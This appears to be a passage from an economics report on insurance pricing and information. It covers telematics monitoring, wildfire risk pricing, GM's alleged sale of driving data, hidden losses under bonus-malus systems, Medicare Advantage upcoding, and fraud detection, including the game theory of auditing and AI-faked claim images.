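| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's yearly profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Yearly gain to the average customer, relative to actual prices | None | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing would reduce monitoring and consumer welfare by comparing it with the most profitable prices. Compared with the prices the insurer actually charged, sharing increases both monitoring and consumer welfare. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the insurer would otherwise have raised its joining discount to about 22%, and they note that regulatory pressure and its own managers had kept it from pricing that way.

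The model also assumes that a device makes every monitored driver safer by the same amount, whatever the reward. With shared scores, rivals offer safe drivers much larger renewal discounts, so a good score is worth more. If bigger rewards lead to more care, as Soleymanian and colleagues' comparison of states suggests, the model understates the benefits of sharing. Jin and Vasserman suggest a patent-like compromise in which the insurer keeps the data to itself for a short time and then has to share it.

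If the safest drivers accept monitoring, an insurer can also infer that those who refuse are riskier and charge them more. That gives the next-safest drivers a reason to accept, and in theory the process continues until only the riskiest refuse. This did not happen here, because many safe drivers dislike monitoring enough to turn down a discount. About 15% of eligible customers took part, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that they were 21% safer than the rest before any change in behaviour. A driver who refuses is therefore only about 3% riskier than the average customer. If 90% accepted and the same gap held, she would be about 23% riskier.

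The insurer did not charge people more for refusing monitoring, mainly to satisfy regulators who disliked any price increase. Jin and Vasserman calculate that the most profitable surcharge would have been only 2.7%, because customers could switch to a rival. Competition may limit surcharges less as monitoring spreads. In the states used for this calculation, no other insurer offered monitoring until late 2016, but by 2017 insurers with more than 60% of the US car insurance market offered it.

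### Protecting houses against wildfire

Homeowners face the same decision about protecting a house against fire, except that the investment lasts for decades. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) models an owner who spends on protection until −D′(r) = 1/p, where r is the spending, D(r) is the damage if there is a fire, and p is the chance of a fire. If that chance is 1%, the last dollar spent has to reduce the damage by $100. The owner is fully insured, so she gets the benefit through a lower premium.

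Boomhower and Fowlie apply this to a landscaping upgrade that replaces wood mulch near the walls with gravel, and swaps a short stretch of wooden fence for fibre cement. At the prices they use, the upgrade costs about $7,500 for a house with a 1,600-square-foot footprint. They assume it lasts 40 years and reduces the chance that a fire destroys the house by 12 percentage points.

Suppose two houses would each cost $600,000 to rebuild, and one has a 1% yearly chance of fire while the other has a 0.1% chance. The upgrade saves an average of $720 a year on the first house and $72 on the second. Over 40 years, at the 5% discount rate Boomhower and Fowlie use, these savings are worth about $12,400 and $1,200, so only the first house should have the upgrade. If the insurer prices each house separately, only the first owner buys it. If the insurer charges both owners for the average risk, the upgrade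 cuts each premium by $396 a year. That is worth about $6,800, which is less than the upgrade costs, so neither owner buys it.

The data represent 2.7 million Californian houses, and the upgrade is worth its cost only for those above about the 80th percentile of wildfire risk. With one price for the whole state, almost none of the riskiest houses would get it. Pricing by one-kilometre squares, which is close to what State Farm does, would bring investment near the efficient level. Expected wildfire losses would fall from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion, and owners would spend $1.7 billion on upgrades. Most of the losses would remain because much of the total comes from houses whose individual risk is too low to justify the upgrade.

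These figures rest on the assumption that owners respond fully to prices and that premiums fall by the full value of the upgrade. Boomhower and Fowlie acknowledge that premiums do not fully reward protection. Pricing a location more precisely gives the owner no reason to lay gravel unless the insurer also lowers her premium for doing so. However, the figures leave out the benefit to neighbours and the likely rise in fire risk, both of which make protection more valuable.

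### Driving data collected without the driver's knowledge

An insurer that secretly obtains driving data can predict losses better and reduce its exposure to the winner's curse. However, its prices will not prevent any accidents, because drivers don't know that their premiums depend on how they brake.

US authorities have accused General Motors (GM) of supplying data in this way. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM enrolled millions of drivers between 2016 and 2024 in Smart Driver, a programme that tracked their driving habits. GM presented it as a way to drive more safely and promised not to share the data with insurers without permission. The states alleged that GM sold the data to brokers, who sold it to insurers, and that some drivers paid higher premiums as a result. Law360's *States Say GM Will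 Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected.

*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that insurers received the number of trips, their start and end times, how often the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether the driver broke the speed limit. Jin and Vasserman's insurer gave drivers a discount for sharing this kind of information, whereas GM allegedly paid bonuses to dealership staff who signed drivers up. The states also alleged that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled, and that brokers and insurers kept the data they had already bought after GM removed these customers from the programme.

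The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, had made similar allegations in January 2025. It said insurers used the data to refuse cover as well as to set rates, and it quoted a driver who told GM, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." The higher premium penalized this driver for past driving, which it could not have influenced.

Several of these cases ended in 2026:

- In January the FTC finalised its order, as MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) reports. The order bans GM for five years from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile reports on individuals for insurers and lenders.
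- In May the California Attorney General (2026) announced a settlement over the sale of hundreds of thousands of Californians' data. The law firm Hunton (2026) gives the amount as $12.75 million and names the brokers as LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk. The settlement needed a court's approval.
- In October GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states. A separate Texas lawsuit against GM, filed in 2024, was still open.

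The FTC order and the October settlement both require GM to get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares driving data. Consent makes it possible for monitoring to encourage careful driving, because a driver who has agreed to share her data knows it is being recorded. But the order and settlement bind GM, not insurers, so they do not require insurers to tell her how her driving affects her premium.

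Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the state alleges that they collected location data from more than 45 million people through software hidden in mobile apps, used it in Allstate's decisions about whom to insure, and sold it to other car insurers.

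## Reporting losses and diagnoses when the report sets the price

Monitoring devices record how people drive, but insurers still learn about most losses from reports, and the person reporting often gains or loses from the report's effect on the price. A car insurance customer can gain by reporting too little, even without making a false statement, because claiming for a loss raises what she pays in later years. An American health insurer that covers older people can likewise gain by reporting as much as it truthfully can, because it receives more public money for each serious illness in its customers' records.

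### When hiding a loss pays

A driver who wants to spend as little as possible should claim for a repair only when it costs more than the extra premiums the claim would bring, after discounting later years. Suppose her premium is £400, a claim would raise it by 25% for one year, and £1 next year is worth 97p to her today. A claim then costs her £97, so she should pay for a £90 repair herself and claim for a £120 one.

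Most bonus-malus systems base the penalty on the number of claims and ignore their size. As Ragulina (2017) notes in *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles*, this leads customers to cover small losses themselves, a habit known as bonus hunger.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, work out the threshold when two insurers compete. Each insurer has a good class, with a premium of θ₁ at the first insurer and θ₂ at the second, and a bad class that costs κ times as much. A customer who reports a loss is in the bad class next year, and one who reports nothing is in the good class. Customers lean towards the cheaper insurer, but some prefer one of the two for other reasons, such as its service. A customer should report a loss only if it exceeds

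b = δ × (κ − 1) × [w × θ₁ + (1 − w) × θ₂]

Here δ is the discount factor, κ − 1 is the penalty as a share of the premium, and w is the chance that she will be with the first insurer next year. Hiding a loss today saves her only one year's penalty because the system has only two classes, and her class in the year after next depends only on what she reports next year. The formula averages the two premiums because she may switch insurers.

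In their base case, a customer has a 10% chance of a loss in each period, and the average loss is 141. The penalty is 25%, the discount factor is 0.97, and the two insurers settle at premiums of about 35.8 and 33.5. The threshold must therefore lie between 8.1 and 8.7, and with their figures for customers' preferences it is about 8.6. Customers hide about 4% of losses. The table applies the same formula and loss distribution to other penalties, keeping premiums at their base-case level.

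| Penalty for a reported loss | Threshold | Share of losses hidden | Share of the money lost that customers hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 8.6 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 17.1 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 25.7 | 13% | 1.2% |

The threshold rises with the premium and in proportion to the penalty, which Liang and colleagues put at 20% to 50% in most systems. In their simulations, both premiums fall when customers respond more strongly to price differences, so stronger competition should also mean fewer hidden losses. The base-case premiums are high compared with the expected loss of 14, partly because 80% of customers would choose the first insurer if both charged the same. The higher premium is also just below the model's maximum.

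### Longer scales and time limits

Reporting a loss costs a customer more when the scale has more than two classes, because she needs several years to climb back. China's compulsory car liability insurance had four classes, in which drivers paid 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of a base premium. A year without a claim moved a driver to the next cheaper class, and any claim returned her to the full base premium. Switching insurers did not help, because insurers shared claim records. Gong (2017), in *Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating*, studied nearly 5,000 cars in one north-eastern province between 2007 and 2013. Economists use "ex post moral hazard" to mean decisions about claiming after a loss, as opposed to carelessness beforehand.

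The table below shows the cost of a report, calculated from the scale with Gong's discount factor of 0.97, for a driver who reports nothing else in the next three years.

| Premium this year, as a share of the base premium | Cost of reporting one loss, as a share of the base premium | Gong's estimate of the share of accidents hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 28% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% | 33% |
| 80% | 57% | 42% |
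| 70% | 57% | 40% |

Drivers in the two cheapest classes lose the same amount by reporting an accident, and their estimated shares of hidden accidents are almost the same. Across all classes, Gong estimates that drivers hid 24% of accidents. The hidden accidents were mostly small and made up 2.5% of the money lost, or 5.9% excluding the largest 3% of losses.

Gong inferred the hidden accidents, which nobody observed, from the sizes of 856 claims, assuming that losses follow a particular mathematical curve and that small ones are missing because drivers did not report them. The claims support the idea that drivers leave small losses unreported, since the smallest claim in each class gets larger as the discount grows while the rest of the distribution barely changes. The estimate is least reliable for the cheapest class, where the model predicts that 9.4% of drivers claim in a year, but 7.2%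 did.

The threshold also changes with time. Enzi and Thonhauser (2026), in *To report or not to report*, model a five-year contract in which a customer in the more expensive class returns to the cheaper one after two years without a claim. As the contract nears its end, she reports smaller and smaller losses because she has less time left to pay the higher premium, though she still hides the very smallest. This pattern doesn't hold for a customer who can still complete two claim-free years before the contract ends. After 1.6 claim-free years, she hides any loss below 15% of the average loss.

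These models assume that the customer knows the penalty. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System* that several countries have let insurers design their own scales since the 1990s, and that most of these insurers publish no clear rules. Customers there learn how much a claim raises their premium only from the quotes they get after it is settled, too late to decide whether to report it.

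### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

If an insurer raises its penalty for claims and claims fall, customers may be driving more carefully or hiding more losses, since the penalty encourages both. Hiding also weakens the incentive to take care, because a driver who can pay for a small repair herself never pays more for that accident than her threshold, the loss size above which she would claim. An insurer can't tell the two responses apart from claims records alone, and drivers with past claims may also be worse drivers, who claim more often whatever the penalty.

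Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, tried to separate the effect of incentives from differences between drivers by looking at how a driver's chance of claiming changes after a claim. Under experience rating, each claim gives a driver a stronger reason to avoid the next one, so if incentives matter, her chance of claiming should fall after a claim. Differences between drivers have the opposite effect on the data, because drivers who have claimed before are more likely to claim again. They tested this on French car insurance data and found no evidence that drivers responded to the incentive.

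Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008), in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, then applied a more detailed model to a Dutch insurer with 20 classes, using about 123,000 contracts and 23,000 claims. The cost of a claim varies widely on the Dutch scale. A driver in class 8, for example, pays 45% of the base premium the next year after no claims and 80% after one. Claim rates were lower where claiming cost more, which is strong evidence that drivers responded to this cost. Tests that assumed less about behaviour mostly found nothing significant, but Abbring and Zavadil have shown that such tests have little power when claims are rare. The French result may therefore be due as much to a weak test as to unresponsive drivers.

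The Dutch data also contain direct evidence of hiding, because customers could withdraw a claim within six months and keep their discount. They withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or 7%. Withdrawals were most common in the middle classes of the premium scale, where a claim raised the premium most, and rare at both ends. Among drivers in the cheaper classes who claimed twice in a year, the second claim tended to be larger, as the threshold rule predicts, because it would cost them even more than the first. Customers must have hidden other losses without ever filing a claim, so the true share of hidden losses is probably higher than 7%.

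Canadian evidence suggests that hiding accidents can distort a whole province's accident figures. Robinson and Zheng (2010), in *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*, compared Ontario, which changed its insurance laws substantially, with Alberta. They conclude that much of Ontario's fall in reported accidents came from a stronger incentive to hide them. Gong reports their estimate as 25% to 45% of the decline in reported accidents in Canada between 1990 and 2005, and describes the Chinese figure of 24% as close to the lower end of that range. This closeness means little, because the Canadian range is a share of a decline and the Chinese figure is a share of all accidents.

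A customer can also hide old claims by changing insurers. Cohen (2005), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, found that customers often under-report past claims when they join a new insurer. An earlier version, Cohen (2002), used more than 200,000 policies from an Israeli car insurer, in a market where insurers did not share claims records. New customers had worse results than existing customers with the same recorded history, which suggests that the new customers had left out some past claims. Customers with poor records were also more likely to leave the insurer, a pattern that Cohen (2012) found again in *Asymmetric Learning in Repeated Contracting*.

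### What hidden losses do to a risk model

An insurer pays only for the losses customers report, so hidden losses do not necessarily make its predictions wrong. In Liang and colleagues' base case, the insurer would see a claim rate of 9.6% instead of 10% and an average claim of about 147 instead of 141. These errors cancel when the two figures are multiplied, and the product is what the insurer will actually pay. The model's predictions will be wrong if someone uses it to predict accidents, or if the penalty changes after the training data were collected.

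Pricing also goes wrong if the insurer counts claims and ignores their size. Gong estimates that drivers who paid 80% of the base premium made 46% fewer claims than drivers who paid all of it, but had only 14% fewer accidents. The accidents they didn't report were small, so their claims cost the insurer only about 18% less per driver. The official 20% discount was close to that, but a discount based on claim counts would have been far too large.

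Insurers nevertheless usually set bonus-malus scales by counting claims. In the standard method that Oh and colleagues describe, the insurer chooses each class's discount to bring predicted claim numbers as close as possible to the underlying claim rates of the drivers in that class. A bigger discount then raises the reporting threshold, so drivers in the class report fewer losses, and the next round of data appears to justify an even bigger discount. An algorithm that refits the scale every year would repeat this cycle faster than an actuary who revises it once a decade.

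Oh and colleagues study a different error in the same method. Young drivers pay more because of their age, then pay more again when they file the claims their age already predicted. Fitting the base rate and the bonus-malus scale together removes most of this double counting, but it would not recover the missing reports.

An insurer that knows customers hide small losses should treat a reported claim as a worse sign than it would if customers reported every loss. *Ex Post Moral Hazard and Bayesian Learning in Insurance* (Ludkovski and Young, 2010) models an insurer that updates its view of each customer from the claims the customer chooses to report. In the model, the best strategy differs between safe and risky customers and can be to report every loss, none, or some at random. A report therefore gives the insurer information about the customer's strategy as well as her driving.

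One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the size of the claim, as in the systems Ragulina describes, where larger claims move the customer more classes toward higher premiums. Suppose the penalty in Liang and colleagues' base case were 5% for claims up to 10 and 25% above that. The reporting threshold would fall from 8.6 to 1.7, and customers would hide fewer than 1% of losses. But a customer with a loss of 11 would then do better to claim only 10. Ragulina also proposes combining smaller surcharges with deductibles (the part of each loss that customers pay themselves) on later claims. Customers would then gain less by leaving the insurer after a claim, because the surcharge they avoid would be smaller.

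Gong also simulated a rule that forces drivers to report every accident. Drivers would take more care and pay higher premiums, and the benefit of the extra care would barely outweigh the cost. The rule would therefore give insurers better data while leaving their customers almost no better off.

### Paying health insurers by diagnosis

In US health insurance for older people, by contrast, insurers have an incentive to report more diagnoses. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a monthly amount for each person. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people, so the government uses risk adjustment, which means it pays more for people with higher predicted costs.

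The government pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by each person's risk score, which averages about 1. The score is the sum of a weight for age and sex and a weight for each serious condition that a clinician recorded in the previous year. For example, if the base rate is $1,000 a month, an insurer receives $1,000 a month for a 72-year-old woman whose weights are, in round numbers, 0.4 for age and sex, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.4 for heart failure. If nobody recorded her heart failure in the previous year, the insurer receives $600, although she is just as ill. Every condition has to be recorded again each year to count.

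An insurer can raise its scores by finding conditions that patients really have, or by recording conditions that the medical evidence does not support. Researchers often call both upcoding. Even accurate extra diagnoses can lead to overpayment, because the government estimates the weights from spending in traditional Medicare, where most payments to doctors depend on the service, not the diagnosis. Suppose doctors there record a condition mainly in its severe form, which costs $3,000 a year, and often leave out mild cases that cost $600. The weight will be worth roughly $3,000, and an insurer that records every mild case will collect that amount for patients who cost $600. The formula was fitted to one set of reporting habits but is used to pay insurers with different habits. A car insurer's model has a similar problem after the penalty changes.

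### How much the extra diagnoses add

Different people choose traditional Medicare and private plans, so comparing average risk scores between the two does not measure upcoding. In *Upcoding*, Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020) instead used the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. If healthy people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the average score rises in traditional Medicare and may fall in the private plan, but the county's average stays the same. If the private plan records more diagnoses for the same people, the county's average rises. With scores 6% higher for the same people in private plans, a shift of 10% of a county's Medicare population into those plans would raise its average by 0.6%.

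Geruso and Layton compared counties where private enrolment grew at different speeds between 2006 and 2011. They found that a person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in Medicare Advantage than it would be in traditional Medicare, and that the difference is larger when insurers are more closely integrated with doctors. Without correction, the higher scores would cost the government about $10 billion a year. The estimate would be wrong if people in counties with fast-growing private enrolment were also becoming sicker. That is less likely because scores rose a year after enrolment did, as expected when each score uses the previous year's diagnoses.

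The government corrects for differences in how diagnoses are recorded by cutting all Medicare Advantage risk scores by 5.9%. A uniform cut underpays an insurer that records diagnoses as traditional Medicare does and still overpays one that searches for them aggressively, so it adds to the pressure to search.

Official estimates of the remaining cost are much higher than Geruso and Layton's, though the programme has also grown a great deal since 2011. In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that the government would pay $84 billion more that year than if the same people were in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion of this to more intensive recording of diagnoses and the rest to healthier people choosing private plans. Its estimate of the total for 2026 was $76 billion. Over the same years the government was phasing in a new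 scoring formula that no longer counts many diagnoses that private plans recorded more often.

### Audits and software that reads medical records

The Medicare agency, CMS, checks scores by asking insurers for the medical records behind a sample of diagnoses. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts every year, up from about 60, and increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. It estimated overbilling at about $17 billion a year, less than half of the commission's $40 billion, though the two figures measure different things. An audit can catch a diagnosis that the record does not support, but it accepts a true diagnosis that traditional Medicare would have missed.

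The value of an audit depends heavily on whether the agency can apply the result to the whole contract. Suppose an insurer receives $12,000 a year for each of 100,000 people, and an audit of 200 of them finds that 5% of the payments were unsupported. The insurer owes $120,000 if it repays only for the sample and $60 million if the agency extends the finding to everyone. A 2023 rule allowed the agency to do this for payments from 2018 onwards, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on procedural grounds in September 2025 in a case brought by the insurer Humana.

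Software that reads medical records makes it cheaper to look for missing diagnoses. Suppose one record in 50 contains an overlooked condition worth $2,400 a year. Searching a record then brings in $48 on average, so a $60 human review loses money but a $1 automated one is profitable. AI tools that write up a consultation from a recording can also increase the number of recorded diagnoses without anyone searching, because they may note conditions that a busy doctor would have left out.

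Geruso and Layton's data are too old to measure how much AI adds, and the commission's estimate covers extra diagnoses from every source. The health department's inspector general has measured one source that automated searches could expand. It reported in October 2024 that insurers received about $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments, many done in people's homes, or in reviews of records linked to those assessments. No other record that year showed treatment for these conditions. Either the patients went without care for serious illnesses or the diagnoses were wrong.

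The agency's audit plan also relies on software, which flags unsupported diagnoses for human coders to verify. This should make it riskier for insurers to report false diagnoses, but it does little to limit the reporting of accurate ones, which better record-reading software is best at finding.

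## Fraud detection when claimants adapt

A customer who does not report a real loss, or a health insurer that looks for every diagnosis a patient has, can profit without making a false statement. Other people commit fraud by inventing or exaggerating losses. To catch them, insurers use software that scores each claim for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to investigators. Claimants learn which claims get paid, so a sign that helps detect fraud this year may not help next year.

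### Auditing as a game

Suppose a false claim pays £2,000. An audit costs the insurer £200 and always reveals the truth, and a claimant caught cheating gets no payment and loses £3,000 in penalties. If the insurer audited every claim, nobody would cheat and the audits would be wasted. If it audited none, cheating would be free money. The game settles where neither side gains by changing what it does, which requires two conditions:

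- Cheating earns nothing on average. If the insurer audits a share *a* of claims, (1 − a) × 2,000 = a × 3,000, so *a* is 40%.
- An audit just pays for itself. If a share *f* of claims are false, f × 2,000 = 200, so *f* is 10%.

The claimants' payoffs determine the audit rate, while the insurer's payoffs determine the share of claims that are false. If a caught claimant lost £8,000 instead of £3,000, the insurer would therefore audit only 20% of claims, but 10% of claims would still be false. Cutting the cost of an audit to £100 would halve that share to 5%.

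Now give the insurer a detector that flags 80% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. It still has to catch 40% of false claims to make cheating unprofitable, and it can do that by auditing half of the flagged claims. Auditing them breaks even when 10% of the flagged claims are false:

0.8f / [0.8f + 0.1(1 − f)] = 10%, so f = 1/73, or about 1.4%

Only 0.3% of the unflagged claims are false, so the insurer pays them without an audit.

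Then claimants learn to evade the detector, and it flags only 30% of false claims. If the insurer doesn't notice and still audits half of the flagged claims, it catches 15% of cheats. A false claim then earns £1,250 on average, so more people make them. Once the insurer adjusts, auditing every flagged claim catches only 30% of cheats, so it must also audit one in seven of the unflagged claims to reach 40%. It will do that only if 10% of the unflagged claims are false:

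0.7f / [0.7f + 0.9(1 − f)] = 10%, so f = 1/8, or 12.5%

This is worse than having no detector. The flagged claims include a disproportionate share of the false ones, so there have to be more false claims in total before the unflagged claims are worth auditing.

| For every 900 honest claims | No detector | Working detector | Evaded detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 100 | 12.5 | 129 |
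| False claims as a share of all claims | 10% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Honest claimants audited | 360 | 45 | 206 |
| Cost of audits and of false claims paid | £200,000 | £25,000 | £206,000 |

The share of claims that are false jumps from 2.6% in the second column to 14.1% in the third. The detector flags 41% of false claims in the second column and 39% in the third, where the insurer has to start auditing unflagged claims.

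### Promising to audit

An insurer committed to auditing 41% of claims would deter everyone from cheating, because a cheat would lose £50 on average. But once nobody cheats, each audit costs £200 and finds nothing, so the insurer would rather stop auditing. Claimants who expect it to stop go back to cheating.

*Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) showed that the outcome in a competitive insurance market depends on whether insurers can credibly promise to audit claims. If they can't, some fraud remains and honest customers pay for it, and in the worst case the market shuts down. Picard proposes that a common agency pay for audits, so that insurers have less reason to skip them.

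In the example, an insurer that could commit would pay no false claims. It would spend just over £72,000 on audits without a detector, £9,000 with a working one and £41,000 with an evaded one, so even the evaded detector would save money. The insurer in the example is worse off with an evaded detector than with none only because it cannot commit.

### Claimants who choose how much to claim

Real claimants also decide how much to claim. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies contracts in which one party sees the outcome and the other must pay to check it. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) describes the insurance version, in which only the policyholder sees the size of her loss unless the insurer pays to verify it.

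In Townsend's setting, the insurer must pay the same amount on every claim it doesn't audit. If unaudited claims of £400 and £900 paid different amounts, claimants would always report whichever paid more. The best contract therefore resembles a deductible. The insurer pays nothing, or a small fixed sum, on small claims without checking them, and audits every larger claim. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) later showed that auditing at random is better still, because auditing every large claim deters more than necessary.

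Keith Crocker and John Morgan, in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (1998), assumed instead that the insurer cannot verify losses but that faking a bigger loss costs the claimant something. Suppose exaggerating by £x takes effort that she values at £x²/2,000. If the policy pays the full amount claimed, she exaggerates until adding another pound would take a pound's worth of effort, which happens at £1,000. If the policy pays only 50p for each extra pound claimed, she stops at £500.

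The insurer can expect that £500 exaggeration and allow for it. If the average loss is £2,000, it can pay half of each claim plus £750, which comes to £2,000 on average. A customer who loses £1,000 then claims £1,500 and receives £1,500, while one who loses £4,000 claims £4,500 and receives £3,000. Crocker and Morgan found that the best policy follows this pattern, overpaying small losses, underpaying large ones and tolerating some exaggeration.

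The result depends on faking being expensive. If software made it ten times cheaper, the same customer would exaggerate by £5,000 when the insurer pays 50p for each extra pound claimed. To keep her exaggeration to £500, the insurer would have to pay only 5p for each extra pound, which would give customers little protection against a large loss.

### Audits guided by a score

In practice, insurers investigate claims that show certain warning signs, or red flags, and pay the rest, rather than choosing claims to audit at random. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, reconciled this practice with the theory. In their model, the insurer ranks every combination of red flags by how much more often it occurs in false claims than in honest ones. The best policy is to audit every claim above some point in the ranking and none below it. The insurer's choice of claims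 isn't random, but a cheat who can't control which flags his claim raises still can't be sure whether it will be audited.

Claimants in the model differ in how much cheating troubles them, so fraud falls gradually as the chance of detection rises. The best audit threshold then leads to some audits that cost more than they recover, because those audits discourage other people from cheating. The investigation unit therefore should not be a profit centre. Investigators also should not get the same bonus for every cheat they catch, since they would then concentrate on the groups of customers in which cheats are easiest to catch.

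Dionne and his co-authors applied this to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer, using 13 red flags such as falsified documents, pressure for a quick settlement and cover bought shortly before the loss. The average claim cost €1,284, an audit cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were false. At the best threshold, the insurer would send 67% of false claims and 4% of honest ones to investigators. That is 9.2% of all claims, and 57.8% of those audits would find fraud. Dionne and his colleagues estimated that this would save €21 million on about 500,000 claims, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

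An audit breaks even when the chance of fraud is €280 / €1,284, or 21.8%, which is also the chance of fraud at the study's threshold. The two match because the main estimate assumes that audits deter nobody. Allowing for deterrence would lower the threshold and raise the saving. However, the €21 million saving is a calculation relative to no auditing, and it assumes that every audit finds the truth and that cheats don't adapt.

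Dionne and colleagues treat adaptation separately, by letting some cheats hide a red flag. The flag remains useful as long as it is more common in false claims than in honest ones. In the inspection game, if cheats hide the flag five times in eight, the detector catches 30% of them instead of 80%. It remains informative until they can hide the flag seven times in eight. Auditing by red flags is still the best policy if the insurer can commit to it, but it saves less than when cheats can't hide flags. Dionne and colleagues leave open what happens when cheats gradually learn to hide evidence and insurers keep changing the flags in response.

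### Moving across the boundary

Computer scientists call the same problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. Someone publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then spend money or effort to change what it measures. A rule that was accurate on past data stops being accurate once people respond to it, so its designer should account for their response when choosing it.

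Suppose an insurer investigates claims with a suspicion score above 50, and each supporting document lowers the score by 10 points. A forged document costs £500. A cheat who stands to gain £2,000 will buy up to four, so he can lower a score of 90 to 50 and avoid investigation. To catch everyone who would have scored above 50 without forgeries, the insurer has to lower its threshold to 10. It then also investigates honest claimants who score between 10 and 50 and have no more documents to send. If a forgery costs £50, the cheat can afford 40 of them, and no threshold based on documents will stop him.

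Insurers don't publish their fraud rules, which slows this process, but claimants can learn from the claims that other people get paid. Dionne and colleagues show that their result holds when cheats know only what they have heard about a few earlier cases. Random audits have an advantage here because claimants can't do anything to avoid them.

### Claims that nobody checks

An insurer learns whether a claim was false only if it audits the claim. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper on decisions such as bail. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if a judge grants it. Similarly, a fraud model trained on past audits learns which claims investigators used to suspect. If the insurer records unaudited claims as honest, the model also learns to treat the methods of undetected fraud as signs of honesty.

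In the data used by Dionne and colleagues, claims handlers had referred 857 files to investigators, who classed 673 as established or suspected fraud. Of about 1,000 files that nobody had referred, 55 contained some sign of fraud. The researchers left those 55 out of the analysis, so every false claim in it was one a handler had noticed. The estimate that red flags would catch 67% of false claims therefore applies to the kind of fraud handlers recognise, and the share for other kinds is probably lower.

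Selective labels also make it hard to notice evasion. While the detector works, the insurer in the inspection game has no reason to audit unflagged claims, so it has no data on them when cheats learn to avoid flags. The hit rate, meaning the share of audits that find fraud, can also mislead the insurer. On flagged claims, it falls from 10% to 4% when evasion begins, then rises to 30% as false claims multiply towards their new level. An insurer that judged the detector by its hit rate would think it had improved threefold, when it was missing 70% of false claims.

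A few random audits of unflagged claims would reveal that claimants had learned to evade the detector. Auditing 50 claims costs £10,000. The audits will usually find nothing while the detector works, and about five false claims once claimants evade it. Under the usual profit test, the insurer would cancel the audits while the detector still worked, because they would cost more than they recovered.

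### AI-made photographs and documents

To support a false claim, a claimant used to need a damaged car or a cooperative garage. Claimants can now fake some of that evidence with image software at almost no cost, which undermines Crocker and Morgan's contract because it depends on falsification being costly.

Allianz UK (2026) describes several attempted frauds. In one, fraudsters took a photograph of a van from its owner's business page on social media, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and submitted it with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. Investigators found the original picture. In another, a claimant sought £80,000 for flood damage to a kitchen that had never flooded. The invoices were fake, and the photograph showed inconsistent ripples and reflections that didn't match the cabinets. A third claimant used AI to put the number plate of a car advertised online onto a different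 Mercedes. In the van and kitchen cases, evidence from outside the submitted picture helped expose the fraud. That is encouraging for insurers, because such evidence can still expose a fake when better image software no longer leaves visible errors.

These are only the cases Allianz caught, so they don't show how common such claims are. Aviva (2026) also reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but doesn't give a count. Its total for 2025 was a record 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, but that total was the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July. Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, 71% more than in 2024, according to Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. One trick it found was submitting the same damaged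 car twice with different number plates.

The Association of British Insurers recorded £1.34 billion of detected fraudulent claims across the industry in 2025, up 14%, while the number of cases fell by 2.7% to 93,900, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The number of cases should have risen if cheap AI tools were mainly producing many small fakes that insurers caught. These figures cover only detected fraud, so there may still have been many fakes that insurers paid. It is also unclear which types of fraud cheats are moving towards. Aviva sees a shift from staged collisions to exaggerated claims, but the association's count of staged and contrived losses rose by 30%, to about 5,600.

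Some of the more dramatic figures are mislabelled. Ventavid, a company that sells to insurers, traces a widely quoted 300% rise in "deepfake" claims to an Allianz UK announcement of May 2024. Ventavid says the original figure covered photo-editing apps used on genuine pictures and documents, and compared 2021/22 with 2022/23.

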